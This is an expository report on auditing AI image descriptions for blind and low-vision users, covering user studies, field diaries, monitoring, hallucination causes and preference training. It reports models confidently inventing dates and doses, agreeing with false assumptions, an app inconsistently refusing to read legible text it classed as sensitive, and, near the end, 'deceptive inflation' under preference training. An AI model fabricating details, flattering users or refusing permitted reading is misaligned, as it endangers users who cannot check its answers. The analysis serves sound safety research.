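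The app was right 76% of the time. Participants caught 49% of its errors on average and did not improve with practice, catching 51% in the first round and 46% in the second. When they accepted a wrong name, they were certain or very certain in 84% of cases, close to the 90% for correct names they accepted. Yet eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to spot.

Touch and weight exposed some mistakes, since a container of broth feels different from a tin of diced tomatoes, but they help little with two cans of the same size. One participant discovered an error only when the app labelled both cans of sparkling water as the same flavour. The test was easier than everyday life in some ways, because participants knew the 15 possible answers, could handle each product and had been told to look for mistakes. Someone who receives a photograph from a friend has none of these advantages.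 Experience with AI tools may help a little. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), the more experienced of 15 blind and low-vision participants knew more about common kinds of error.

A person who notices an error may still blame the wrong cause. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that participants in their first six interviews often attributed errors to their own camera position or lighting when little was at stake.

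They were partly right, because blur and bad framing do make models less accurate, as Garg and colleagues showed. A bad photograph explains why a model could not read a label, but the model could still have reported that the label was unreadable. Inventing a flavour instead is the model's error. Six interviews cannot establish how common this self-blame is, but where it occurs, it gives users another reason not to report errors.

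### Ratings of fear and usefulness

Navigation is a harder case because a description that is pleasant to hear can still be dangerous to follow. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, created VL-Guide, a dataset of directions with a model that scores them. Six blind or low-vision people first rated AI answers to requests such as how to enter a particular shop. They judged how afraid the directions would make them, whether they could act on the directions, whether the information was sufficient and concise, and how good the answer was overall. Four people, including two from the first round, then compared revised answers.

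The ratings led to improvements that checking the descriptions against the photographs would not have suggested. Participants wanted a brief overview followed by specific details, and distances in metres or steps. They had little use for generic warnings to watch out for cars. They disagreed on how much detail to include.

Participants generally found the first answers reassuring and possible to follow. Later, 25 sighted annotators checked a new set of answers against the photographs and frequently found wrong directions and distances. They also marked nearly 1,000 answers as containing hallucinations, but that category included repetition and illogically ordered steps, so the total is not a count of fabrications.

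The two groups judged different answers, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the blind participants missed. But it illustrates why a low fear score doesn't prove that directions are safe. Someone who hears a clear instruction to turn left and walk five steps may feel calm even if there is a kerb after the third step.

In the second round, participants also tended to prefer answers that a person had corrected, without knowing which ones those were. They might have been able to sense accuracy, but the corrected answers may just have been clearer.

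Blind evaluators can catch contradictions within the text. One of the paper's examples of an improved answer places a building on the user's left, then includes the instruction "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction." Ten o'clock is to the left, so anyone familiar with clock directions could catch the mistake without seeing the photograph.

Kim and colleagues recognised that sighted annotators could not judge a blind person's experience, so they turned some of the earlier criteria into ones that annotators could check by looking at the image. They replaced actionability with the accuracy of directions and distances, and fear with checks for hazards and hallucinations. But the sighted annotators also rated sufficiency and conciseness on blind people's behalf. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with sufficiency and only 0.35 with freedom from hallucination. The yes-or-no scale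 for hallucination may have lowered the second figure, but a single overall rating is still a poor measure of whether a description is true, even when the raters can see the image.

### A procedure for both groups

The evidence supports giving each group the questions it can answer, in this order:

1. Blind evaluators read each request before anyone generates a description. They list the facts they would need and set the harm weights.
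2. Two sighted checkers verify every claim against the photograph, as they would when auditing a judge model.
3. Blind evaluators rate the description for relevance, usefulness and burden. They also rate its plausibility and flag anything that contradicts itself or what they know.
4. Both groups discuss the cases where their judgments conflict.

In the second and third steps, neither group should know the other's verdicts or which model wrote the description. The developer should also shuffle the order of the descriptions. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* shuffled them and also changed each system's neutral letter label from one video to the next, so that raters could not learn to recognise a system by its letter.

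Blind evaluators should judge burden, the time and attention a description takes, using their own screen readers at their usual speed. In Huh and colleagues' study, some participants could not use the spreadsheets with a screen reader, so the researchers read the answers aloud. That is a reasonable way to collect opinions about content, but it gives little evidence of how tiring an answer would be in daily use.

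Plausibility ratings become useful once the developer knows which claims are false. A false claim that blind evaluators find plausible is especially dangerous, because nothing prompts the reader to check it. If the evaluators reject a true claim, the model may need to explain what the claim is based on. Developers can use these ratings to decide which errors to fix first, but should never count them towards accuracy.

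Blind evaluators may like a description that contains a false claim, or find a contradiction that the sighted checkers missed. The sighted checkers may also disagree with each other about what is legible. For 160 of Huh and colleagues' 600 questions, the experts and the majority of crowd workers disagreed about whether the photograph contained an answer.

In the discussion, the sighted checkers should explain exactly what they see, and the blind evaluators should decide how much it matters. If the person who took the photograph is present, what they know is also evidence. For example, if they bought only pears, they have good reason to question a verdict that the tin contains peaches.

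### A confident wrong date and a hesitant right one

Suppose a blind student finds a pack of cooked chicken in a shared fridge on 10 November 2026, photographs it and asks for the use-by date. The pack says 4 November, printed as "04 NOV", but the zero is faint. Two models answer:

- **Confident:** "The use-by date is 14 November 2026, in black print on the white strip below the storage instructions."
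- **Hesitant:** "The use-by date looks like 4 November 2026, but the first digit is faint, so please check before you eat it."

Five blind evaluators rate both answers from 1 to 3 without knowing the real date, and two sighted checkers use the photograph to rate correctness. The scores are invented, but they follow the pattern Huh and colleagues found, in which people trust an answer more when it is detailed and less when it expresses doubt.

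| Rating (3 is best) | Confident, wrong | Hesitant, right |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (blind) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Usefulness (blind) | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Low burden (blind) | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Plausibility (blind) | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Correctness (sighted) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| **Average of blind ratings** | **2.85** | **2.20** |
| **Average of all five** | **2.48** | **2.36** |

If only the blind evaluators' ratings count, the wrong answer scores much higher. Averaging in the sighted checkers' score, which matters most, does not solve the problem because the four good ratings outweigh it. A developer who chose a model this way would choose the one that tells the student to eat chicken six days past its date.

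The developer should use correctness as a filter, rejecting any answer with a false claim that could cause injury, however much people like it. The developer should then rank the remaining answers by blind evaluators' ratings.

Those ratings still matter for the hesitant answer. Once the evaluators learn the true date, they will probably change their minds about which answer is more useful, but they may still find the hesitant one too long. One of them might suggest, "Probably 4 November. The first digit is faint." The sighted checkers can confirm that this shorter version is accurate, and the student gets the same warning in less time.

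### Keeping blind people in charge of the standard

One reasonable worry is that this arrangement could sideline blind people, because sighted people have the last word on what is true in descriptions made for blind readers. If a company found blind evaluators slow or expensive to recruit, it might keep the fact-checking and drop everything else. Its descriptions would then be accurate but cover only what sighted people considered important.

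The safeguard is to have blind people make the decisions that determine the score. They choose the criteria, so a model cannot pass just by describing the scenery correctly. They list the facts a description needs, so leaving out a lipstick's colour name counts as an omission even if a sighted checker thinks "red" is enough. They also set the harm weights, with specialist advice where necessary. Sighted checkers only report what is in the photograph.

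In VL-Guide, GPT-4o mini wrote most of the navigation requests, sighted annotators filtered them, and BLV participants judged their quality only afterwards. Kim and colleagues wanted everyone to rate answers to identical requests, which makes comparison easier. They could have done this with requests written by blind people, and the test would then have been based on what blind people want to know.

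Blind people's accounts are a good starting point for harm weights. Hong and Kacorri's participants cared most about errors in bills, banknotes, expiry dates and other important numbers. Sakib and colleagues interviewed someone who would double-check anything about medicine but did not care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. Someone with diabetes might care a great deal whether it held Coke or Diet Coke. The panel should therefore include people with different health conditions and ways of living. When they disagree about an error that could injure someone, the developer should use the highest weight any of them can justify, because an average would understate the risk to the person most likely to be hurt.

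## Measuring errors in everyday use

A laboratory test uses a fixed list of photographs and questions and ends when the model has answered. Testing a model on Garg and colleagues' product photographs, for example, shows how often it misnames a blurred tin, but not what a person does next. In everyday use, people retake the photograph, ask about something the first description left out, and then decide whether to act on the answer. To find out how often this process goes wrong, a developer needs a field study that records what people ask at home and at work and checks the answers afterwards.

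### Two weeks with VisionPal

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app called VisionPal for two weeks in late 2024. They built their own app, modelled on Seeing AI, because commercial apps don't let researchers collect usage data. Users took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could then ask follow-up questions. A short survey asked them how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the information, where they were and what they had wanted to know. The app saved the photographs and conversations, and the researchers reviewed them with each participant in a final interview.

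Participants made 551 entries and asked a total of 626 follow-up questions in 375 of them. They asked about medicine doses, expiry dates and whether a sausage was cooked. One participant, a Paralympic athlete, used the app on a treadmill to make sure her guide dog was still nearby.

Three researchers coded two participants' diaries together to settle the rules, then divided the rest, and one of them reviewed all the codes. A first description scored 3 if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one and 1 if it had more. Hallucinations included both fabrications and misreadings, such as a wrong seat number. The average score was 2.91, and 92% of descriptions had no hallucinations.

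For each follow-up question, the researchers first decided whether the photograph contained enough evidence to answer it. They then sorted the responses to the 549 answerable questions into seven groups.

| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 311 | 56.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
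| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| No response because of a technical fault | 18 | 3.3% |

The study's main figure of 22.2% is the 122 partly or entirely false answers divided by all answerable questions, including those the app did not answer. Of the 468 answers participants received, 26% were partly or entirely false.

Questions about text and graphics had the worst results. Of 156 such questions, the app gave false information on 54 (34.6%) and no answer to 38. It therefore got something wrong in 46% of the questions it answered. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or confusing 100 mg with 200 mg.

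The photographs contained the answers to all 59 questions that the app declined. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call these abstentions, but many were refusals. The app declined 28 questions about text, mostly because it classed the content as sensitive. It did this inconsistently, refusing to read one participant's envelope but reading another's letter in full, including details of his salary. When text was illegible, however, it tended to guess.

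Those guesses matter because the 22.2% leaves out the 77 questions that the photographs could not answer. If the app declined to answer all 77, it gave false information for 19% of the 626 questions. If it invented answers to all 77, the figure was 32%.

### Why follow-up questions failed more often

Part of the gap between the first descriptions and the later answers comes from the scoring. A description could get full marks while leaving out almost everything, but an answer had to be complete to count as fully correct. Comparing only false statements is fairer, and the gap is still large. 8% of first descriptions contained at least one false statement, compared with 26% of the answers participants received.

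The main reason is probably that the user, not the model, chose the subject of a follow-up question. In its one sentence, the model could just mention a frozen meal, but if the user then asked how long to cook it, the model had to read the small print. Small print doesn't explain all the errors, because 17% of the answerable questions on other subjects also got false information.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest two further causes. Training on human ratings may reward answers that sound helpful over accurate ones, and models become less reliable as conversations get longer. The second probably had little effect here, since participants asked an average of 1.7 questions per conversation and never more than seven. A developer can check whether the earlier conversation contributed to errors by asking each follow-up question again in a new conversation, with only the photograph, and seeing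 if the answers improve.

### Higher trust than in the earlier captions

The 2024 diary study by Gonzalez and colleagues used a similar app with an older Microsoft captioning model, which could not answer questions.

| | Older captioning model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 1.96 out of 3 | 2.91 out of 3 |
| Satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |
| Trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |

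On the older four-point scale, the new trust score would be 3.07. The accuracy scores are harder to compare. In the earlier study, a caption got 3 only if it matched how a person would describe the scene, but in the later one it only had to be free of hallucinations. The caption "a table" could therefore get full marks only on the later scale. GPT-4o very probably described photographs better, but the two averages can't show by how much.

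Participants in the later study gave only 26 of their 446 rated entries a trust score of 1 or 2. This figure is roughly comparable with the 122 false answers, but not exactly, because one entry could contain several answers and 105 entries were incomplete. Low scores usually followed errors that participants could discover. One participant boarded a plane and found that the app had misread the seat number. Another asked whether some cheese had blue mould, and the app said it could see none, but a friend who was there saw some. A third participant gradually stopped checking answers after a series of accurate ones.

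### Limits of the study and how to improve on it

The 22.2% figure is not a reliable estimate of an app's error rate in late 2026. It comes from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Also, six of the 20 participants asked half of the questions, so the result depends heavily on what those six photographed.

All the participants already used apps of this kind, and beginners might take worse photographs or be slower to suspect an error. Participants also knew that researchers would see their entries, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the AI alone. Both may have discouraged the riskiest uses, although 91 entries still contained sensitive material such as medical or financial details. The one-sentence descriptions were meant to encourage questions. An app that begins with a long paragraph would probably get fewer questions,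 but the paragraph could contain more errors.

A developer can copy most of this design but should include beginners and use the released app instead of a replica. Two people should also code some of the entries independently, so the developer can measure how often they agree.

The study should also measure how many errors participants notice. In the final interview, the researchers can go through each false answer and ask whether the participant noticed at the time that it was wrong. Answers about medicines and allergens can't wait until then, so someone should check them every day and contact the participant immediately about any dangerous error, first asking whether they had noticed it.

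### Field studies of Be My AI

*Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 people who had used Be My AI for at least two months. Five used it to learn the layout of keypads, such as those on microwaves, but six found it inadequate for dials on washing machines and thermostats. One woman instead called a human volunteer, who told her that her thermostat was set to 69, asked what temperature she wanted, and had her keep turning the dial until it reached 71. Interviews like these are a good way to learn what an app can't do, but they can't be used to count errors that nobody noticed or remembered.

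For *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland collected 363 conversations from 11 blind people as they used Be My AI over ten days. In *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand*, Mirchandani (October 2026) reported that the app often gave users lengthy answers instead of the specific information they needed. In a typical conversation, the user contributed 10 words and the app 160. The app also described the first photograph in each conversation before the user could ask anything, which six participants considered a critical limitation.

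Participants said most of their conversations succeeded, but their reports can't show whether the answers were true. One woman asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and heard "February 2024", which she knew was too old to be right. A few participants accepted incorrect answers, typically about complicated layouts they couldn't easily check, such as microwave panels and washing machine knobs.

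Corrections that the app makes when a user questions it also need to be checked. In a supermarket, the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, and the participant asked whether the label actually said $69.99. In cases like this the app changed its answer to the right one, but the researchers could not tell whether the new answer came from the image or from the user's suggestion.

Simple ratings were unreliable too. In a laboratory session before the diary, the researchers asked participants whether a description had been helpful. Eight responded positively, including a woman who could not find the door from the app's answers alone. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest that people may want to be positive about technology they are testing. A company that counts thumbs-up ratings could easily overestimate how accurate its descriptions are.

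### Errors in live video

Live video is harder to audit because the scene changes while the model is responding. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT's Live Video Chat*, a study presented in October 2025, examined how well the feature helped blind and visually impaired people in real settings. ChatGPT gave encouragement such as "You're almost there! Keep going!" even when its directions were wrong. It also failed to retain routes people had already taken. Instead of reading the label on some oregano, it described the ingredients oregano usually has.

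The oregano answer might even have been correct, since many jars contain only oregano. An auditor can catch this kind of guess only by checking whether the label was visible when the model answered. The encouragement is dangerous because it gives a person who is going the wrong way a reason to continue, but a checker who looked only at claims about objects might not count it as an error.

An audit of live video needs the recording, the speech and the time of each instruction. The checker should compare each instruction with what was in front of the person when they heard it, because "turn left now" can be right when the model receives the image and wrong two seconds later. The study predates the live features that Google released in 2026, so its examples are not evidence of how often those features make mistakes.

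### Why complaints understate errors

Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a week, 20% of them are wrong, and users notice a quarter of the errors. Users would then notice 500 of the 2,000 errors, so even if they reported every one, only 5% of answers would draw a justified complaint. If they reported only one in ten, the company would get 50 complaints, and a manager who estimated the error rate from complaints would put it at 0.5%.

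The assumption that users notice a quarter of errors is invented but plausible. Hong and Kacorri's participants caught only about half of the app's errors, even though they were holding the products and looking for mistakes. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey has a similar weakness, because respondents could report only the harms they had traced to an error.

Complaints can also fall when a company switches to a worse model, for example if the new model makes slightly more errors but the errors sound more reasonable.

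| In 10,000 answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Share of errors that users notice | 25% | 15% |
| Errors noticed | 500 | 330 |
| Complaints, if users report one in ten | 50 | 33 |

Complaints fall by a third although errors rise by a tenth. The company could easily conclude that the new model was better.

### Monitoring a released service

A company that wants to know its real error rate needs a random sample of conversations, including those that nobody complained about. It should ask users to let it keep some of their conversations, and allow them to withdraw any conversation later. A general request isn't enough, because a blind user may not know that a bank card is visible behind the tin they photographed. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues told participants which personal details they had found in each conversation, then asked whether to share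 it in full, with those details removed, or not at all. Participants withheld ten of the 418 conversations collected in the laboratory and the diary, and the researchers redacted 43 images or pieces of text.

Software can do some of the redaction. Stony Brook University's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025) describes FiG-Priv, a system that protects sensitive information in such photographs but keeps them useful to a visual assistant. For an audit of medicine labels, the masking should cover the patient's name but leave the dose legible. Ordinary users will probably withhold more than paid participants did, especially letters and prescriptions. The sample would then contain too few questions about text, which had the worst results in the VisionPal study. A paid panel of blind users who agree to share such material can help supply more of these questions.

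Each month, sighted checkers should compare a random sample of answers with the photographs. They should record whether each question was answerable, whether the response contained anything false, and whether a response that gave no answer was an abstention or a refusal. Small samples can miss real changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15%, the company needs about 900 answers from before the change and 900 from after. It needs more if a few people account for many of the answers.

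Before each model update, the developer should run the old and new models on the same stored questions and check which answers changed. Suppose the old model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 190 wrong. The new model may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 40, and chance could easily explain a difference of ten. If three of the new errors are wrong doses, the developer should hold back the update until those errors are fixed.

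Follow-up questions complicate these tests, because a recorded question may make no sense after a different first description. The developer can give both models the recorded conversation up to that question, and ask some blind testers to hold new conversations with the new model. A supplier may also change its model without the app's developer doing anything. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues avoided this by using a dated version of GPT-4o. If a supplier doesn't offer one, the developer should repeat the test every week.

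Users also need to be able to report errors easily with a screen reader. During the Maryland study, Be My AI had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at the end of a chat, but a user may not learn until days later that a date or dose was wrong, so every saved answer should have its own report button. The form should accept a spoken explanation, offer to attach the photograph and ask how the user discovered the error. If most users say that a sighted visitor noticed it, people who live alone are probably missing the same kinds of errors.

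Someone at the company should read any report of possible injury the day it arrives, try similar photographs to see whether the error recurs, and warn other users if it does. The developer should then add those photographs to the stored test, so that the next update has to describe them correctly.

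## Finding out why a model describes what is not there

When monitoring finds an error, the developer needs to know its cause before choosing a remedy. Suppose a blind woman photographs a tin of chickpeas and hears that it contains tomatoes. The label may have been too small or blurred for the model to read, or the photo may have shown enough detail and the model still gave the more common answer. A larger picture of the label would probably help only in the first case.

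### Detail that is lost or unused

Many systems shrink a photograph before encoding it. LLaVA-1.5, which researchers still study, takes images 336 pixels wide, so a digit 40 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 3 pixels. Newer models often accept larger images or divide them into tiles.

More detail can disappear in the conversion step between the encoder and the language model. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to reconstruct the encoder's output from the converted version. In one VizWiz photograph, LLaVA gave the fifth number as 18 when it was 8, and patches showing the 8 were among the ten worst reconstructed. Poor reconstruction of the relevant patches was associated with more wrong answers for LLaVA and Idefics2, but not clearly for Qwen2.5-VL. However, the separate network may have failed to recover detail that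 was still in the converted version.

Sometimes the detail reaches the language model but doesn't determine the answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two open models about the colour, material or shape of objects, then checked which words the models' internal representations of each object favoured. They estimate that these representations contained evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

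Finding the right answer inside a model doesn't prove that the model could have used it. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) tested three models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The right answer appeared in the middle layers in 68% to 91% of the models' errors. The test was lenient because there were only two likely answers and a match in one layer out of twelve or more was enough. Replacing the internal state at those layers with one from a correctly answered question almost never corrected the error. Both studies asked about whole objects and their obvious features, so their percentages are weak evidence about misread doses in small print.

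### How the language prior fills the gap

To see when expectation beats evidence, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Eleven open models followed the image in 64% to 82% of these conflicts when the picture was clear. The researchers then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this equation:

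log odds of following the image = *a* × log(clarity) − *b* × (strength of the prior) + *c*

They measured the strength of the prior by asking the question without the image. Clarity and the prior had separate effects. In tests that blurred images at the size the model receives, the strongest blur lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also followed the image less as it became less clear. But the two factors explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between answers, so the equation cannot predict whether a particular answer is wrong.

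Ordinary training does little to discourage this reliance on the prior. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that the best model that ignores images has a training loss only I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) higher than the best model that uses them, where I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) is the information the image *V* adds about the answer *A* beyond what the question *Q* provides. If nearly every banana in the training data is yellow, answering "yellow" without using the picture barely raises a model's loss. Training data also rarely include questions paired with blank or unrelated pictures, so the model gets little practice in declining to answer them.

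But the prior is often useful. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened image features and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss (*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*). If a thumb covers two letters of "chickpeas", the prior will probably supply the right ones.

### Familiar companions, long descriptions and false assumptions

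Objects in the picture can also lead a model to make errors about what is around them. *HalLoc* (2025) gives the example of a model that calls a lemon purple because there is an aubergine beside it. A plate and a knife can likewise lead a model to invent a fork. In an example from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), LLaVA added a dining table, a chair and a book in the later part of a long description.

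Invented objects tend to appear late in a description, but length itself may not be the cause. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested three older models on 500 photographs. Invented objects appeared earlier when the researchers cropped each picture to about a third of its area, and also when they supplied two sentences of description and asked for other details. Their explanation is that the model runs out of things it can recognise but continues because a complete description seems to require more. They also gave each picture five different prompts, and on average about 70% of the invented objects appeared in more than one response, so asking again in different words may produce the same false detail.

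Length can help identify errors in long descriptions, but not in short answers such as a dose. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, longer responses were more likely to contain hallucinations, but length predicted errors in short answers to specific questions no better than chance.

A question based on a false assumption can introduce an error too. Asking a model to read a sticker that isn't there makes the words of a typical sticker more likely. The model may also have learned sycophancy, which *PENDULUM* (2025) describes as putting agreement with the user ahead of factual correctness. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) found little of it on 100 everyday photographs and much more on morally charged images. But models often accepted false assumptions in questions about the EgoBlind videos, which also showed ordinary scenes.

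### Comparing a word's probability with and without the image

The most direct way to measure how much the image contributed to a word is to run the model twice, with the same question and the same earlier words, and remove the image the second time:

log ratio = ln [P(word | image, question, earlier words) / P(word | question, earlier words)]

Suppose "tomato" has a probability of 0.62 with the image and 0.58 without it. The log ratio is about 0.07, so the image barely changed the word's probability. If the probability without the image is 0.02, the log ratio is about 3.4, because the image made the word 31 times as likely. A negative log ratio means that the image made the word less likely, although the word may still be the model's first choice.

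A low ratio is a sign that the picture gives weak evidence for a word, but the word may still be correct. If the woman asks whether this is the tin of tomatoes for her pasta sauce, "tomato" will be likely before the model uses the picture, so its ratio may be low even if the tin does contain tomatoes. A word with a high ratio can be wrong, because a smudged 6 may look like an 8, or a plate and knife may make "fork" more likely even when there is no fork.

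Shin (2026), in *BTS*, uses the name "blind trust syndrome" for cases where the image barely changes the model's predictions and the chosen word was already likely without it. The BTS score combines these two conditions:

BTS = P(word without the image) × (1 − JSD / ln 2)

The word is the model's first choice when it has the image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's next-word probabilities differ with and without the image. It ranges from 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical to ln 2 when they have no words in common. If "chickpea" is the only alternative to "tomato", the score is about 0.58 when the probability of "tomato" without the image is 0.58, and about 0.01 when that probability is 0.02.

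Shin tested both measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to POPE questions. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the BTS score would rank the wrong one as more suspicious 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the question set. The simple log ratio did better, at 78% to 81%. In 50 captions, the average BTS score for content words rose from 0.34 in the first 25 tokens to 0.52 after the fiftieth. That fits the tendency for errors to come late, but it doesn't show that the later words were false, because the run without the image still receives the caption's earlier words, which already contain information from the picture.

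### Contrastive decoding

*Contrastive decoding* uses the same comparison to change the model's choice of words. Shin's version gives each candidate this score:

score = ln P(word with the image) + α × log ratio

A larger α favours words that the image made more likely. Only words with at least a tenth of the first choice's probability can compete. Here is an invented example with α = 3, the setting Shin used for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

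| Word | Probability with image | Probability without | Log ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomatoes | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.15 | −1.14 |
| chickpeas | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 3.24 |

The model would normally choose "tomatoes", but the correction changes its choice to "chickpeas". Shin also tested a gate that applies the correction only when the model's first choice is a content word with a negative log ratio, as "tomatoes" is here.

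On the hardest POPE questions, accuracy rose only slightly, from 83.58% to 84.50%, because the correction fixed 38 wrong answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. The gated version gave the same yes-or-no answers as the always-on version while editing 70% to 76% fewer responses. In 500 long captions, however, the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 25.7% to 27.7% with the gate and to 28.2% without it. Shin suggests that the correction penalises true words that follow naturally from earlier parts of the caption, but did not test this explanation. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, adds that suppressing the prior can remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous.

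Earlier results looked better partly because researchers compared them with weaker baselines. Visual contrastive decoding, a 2023 method that uses a noisy image instead of no image, raised accuracy on the hardest POPE questions from 78.96% to 80.88%, but its baseline picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Shin's baseline always picked the most likely word and reached 83.58% without any correction, while a version of the noisy-image method lowered accuracy to 80.71%. The question sets and settings differed, but Yin and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that much of the reported gain came from making word choice less random.

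### Tests that need only the answers

Many commercial models do not give developers word probabilities. A developer can estimate them by setting the model to sample its words and asking the same question 50 times with the image and 50 times without it. If "tomato" comes up 31 times with the image and 29 times without, the image probably contributed little. The wording should stay the same because *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that models did worse when told to guess than when the question implied that there was an image.

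Five simple tests can then narrow down the cause:

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the photograph with a blank image | The same wrong answer | Language prior |
| Swap in a similar tin with a different label | The answer stays the same | Language prior |
| Crop the label from the full-size photograph, or enlarge it | The answer becomes right | Detail lost when the image shrank |
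| Turn the photograph upright | The answer becomes right | Trouble reading rotated text |
| Ask about a sticker that isn't there, then ask whether there is one | The model describes the sticker, then says there is none | Agreement with a false assumption |

**Blank image.** Hong and Quan (2026) found in *To See or To Please* that Qwen3-VL models declined to answer about a black image 93% to 98% of the time, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer 72% of the time. In 28% of cases across nine open models, the black image clearly changed the model's word probabilities, but the model still invented an answer. An invented answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the missing picture. When Asadi and colleagues supplied no image, leading models from late 2025 confidently described one more than 60% of the time on average, sometimes with number plates or expiry dates. A blind user whose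 photo failed to upload could hear an invented expiry date.

A model can pass the blank-image test but fail when the photograph is swapped for a similar one. After Ahmed and colleagues trained a model on ordinary examples and blank images, it never treated a blank image as evidence, but it treated 92% of wrong pictures of the same general kind as evidence. A photograph of a tin should therefore be swapped for one of another tin, not a landscape. If the answer changes to match the new label, the model can read labels like that one, and the original photograph is the more likely problem. To test whether the model mentions a fork because it sees a plate and knife, the developer can cover them and see whether the fork disappears from the description.

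**Cropped or enlarged text.** The crop has to come from the original photograph, because enlarging the shrunken version adds no detail. If a sighted checker can read the crop easily and the model still answers "tomatoes", lack of detail is probably not the cause. Cropping does not always help. When Vankadaru and DuTell cropped clear pictures to the unexpected object, eight of nine models followed the image less often. Restoring the sharp version of a blurred object helped all nine, by 10 to 35 points. But an app cannot recover detail that the camera never captured, so the user would have to take another photograph.

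Garg and colleagues showed that rotating photographs harms some models much more than others, so a quick test for rotation is worth running on every misread label. The developer should also rotate some photographs that the model reads correctly, to check whether this causes errors.

A model may describe a sticker that isn't in a picture of medicine because the question falsely assumed there was one. If the model also answers "yes" when asked whether there is a sticker, the wording of the first question was probably not the only cause. The model may have mistaken part of the printed label for a sticker, or expected one because the picture shows medicine. Testing the model with a blank image can help separate these explanations.

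An error can have more than one cause. If the model answers "tomatoes" for both the original photograph and a blank image, but correctly answers "chickpeas" when the label is enlarged, the original lacked usable detail and the model relied on its prior expectations instead. The developer should run the tests on a random sample of errors and count how often each result occurs. If cropping corrects 60 of 100 misread labels, the developer should try changing how the app prepares images before retraining the model, and check that cropping does not make correct answers wrong.

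## Training for faithfulness when users cannot report the errors

Rotating or cropping a photograph can correct some errors without changing the model. But if the model describes a tin of chickpeas as tomatoes even when the label is large and sharp, the developer has to train it further, usually on examples of better and worse answers. Somebody has to decide which answers are better, and blind users can't check them against the photographs.

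For the pack of chicken with the faint use-by date, one answer confidently gave a wrong date and the other gave the right date with a warning. Blind evaluators often find wrong answers plausible, so suppose four out of five prefer the confident answer. Training on those choices would make the model more likely to state wrong dates confidently and less likely to mention faint print. Collecting more ratings would not help, because they would only measure the same preference more precisely.

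*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically for AI systems in general. It models human raters who observe only part of what happened, and proves that training on their choices can go wrong in predictable ways. One is "deceptive inflation", in which the system makes its results look better than they are. This can happen even when the raters choose sensibly on the evidence they have and the model has no intention to deceive, because training makes whatever the raters rewarded more likely.

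### How preference training works

*Preference training* starts with pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. In the older method, the developer uses the pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score *r*. The scores predict which answer a rater will choose:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If 80% of raters prefer the confident date, the reward model learns to score it about 1.39 higher than the hesitant one, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. Then, in reinforcement learning, the VLM writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the VLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helps keep the text fluent.

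*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the VLM on the pairs themselves. If *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(*y*⁺) / P₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(P(*y*⁻) / P₀(*y*⁻))])

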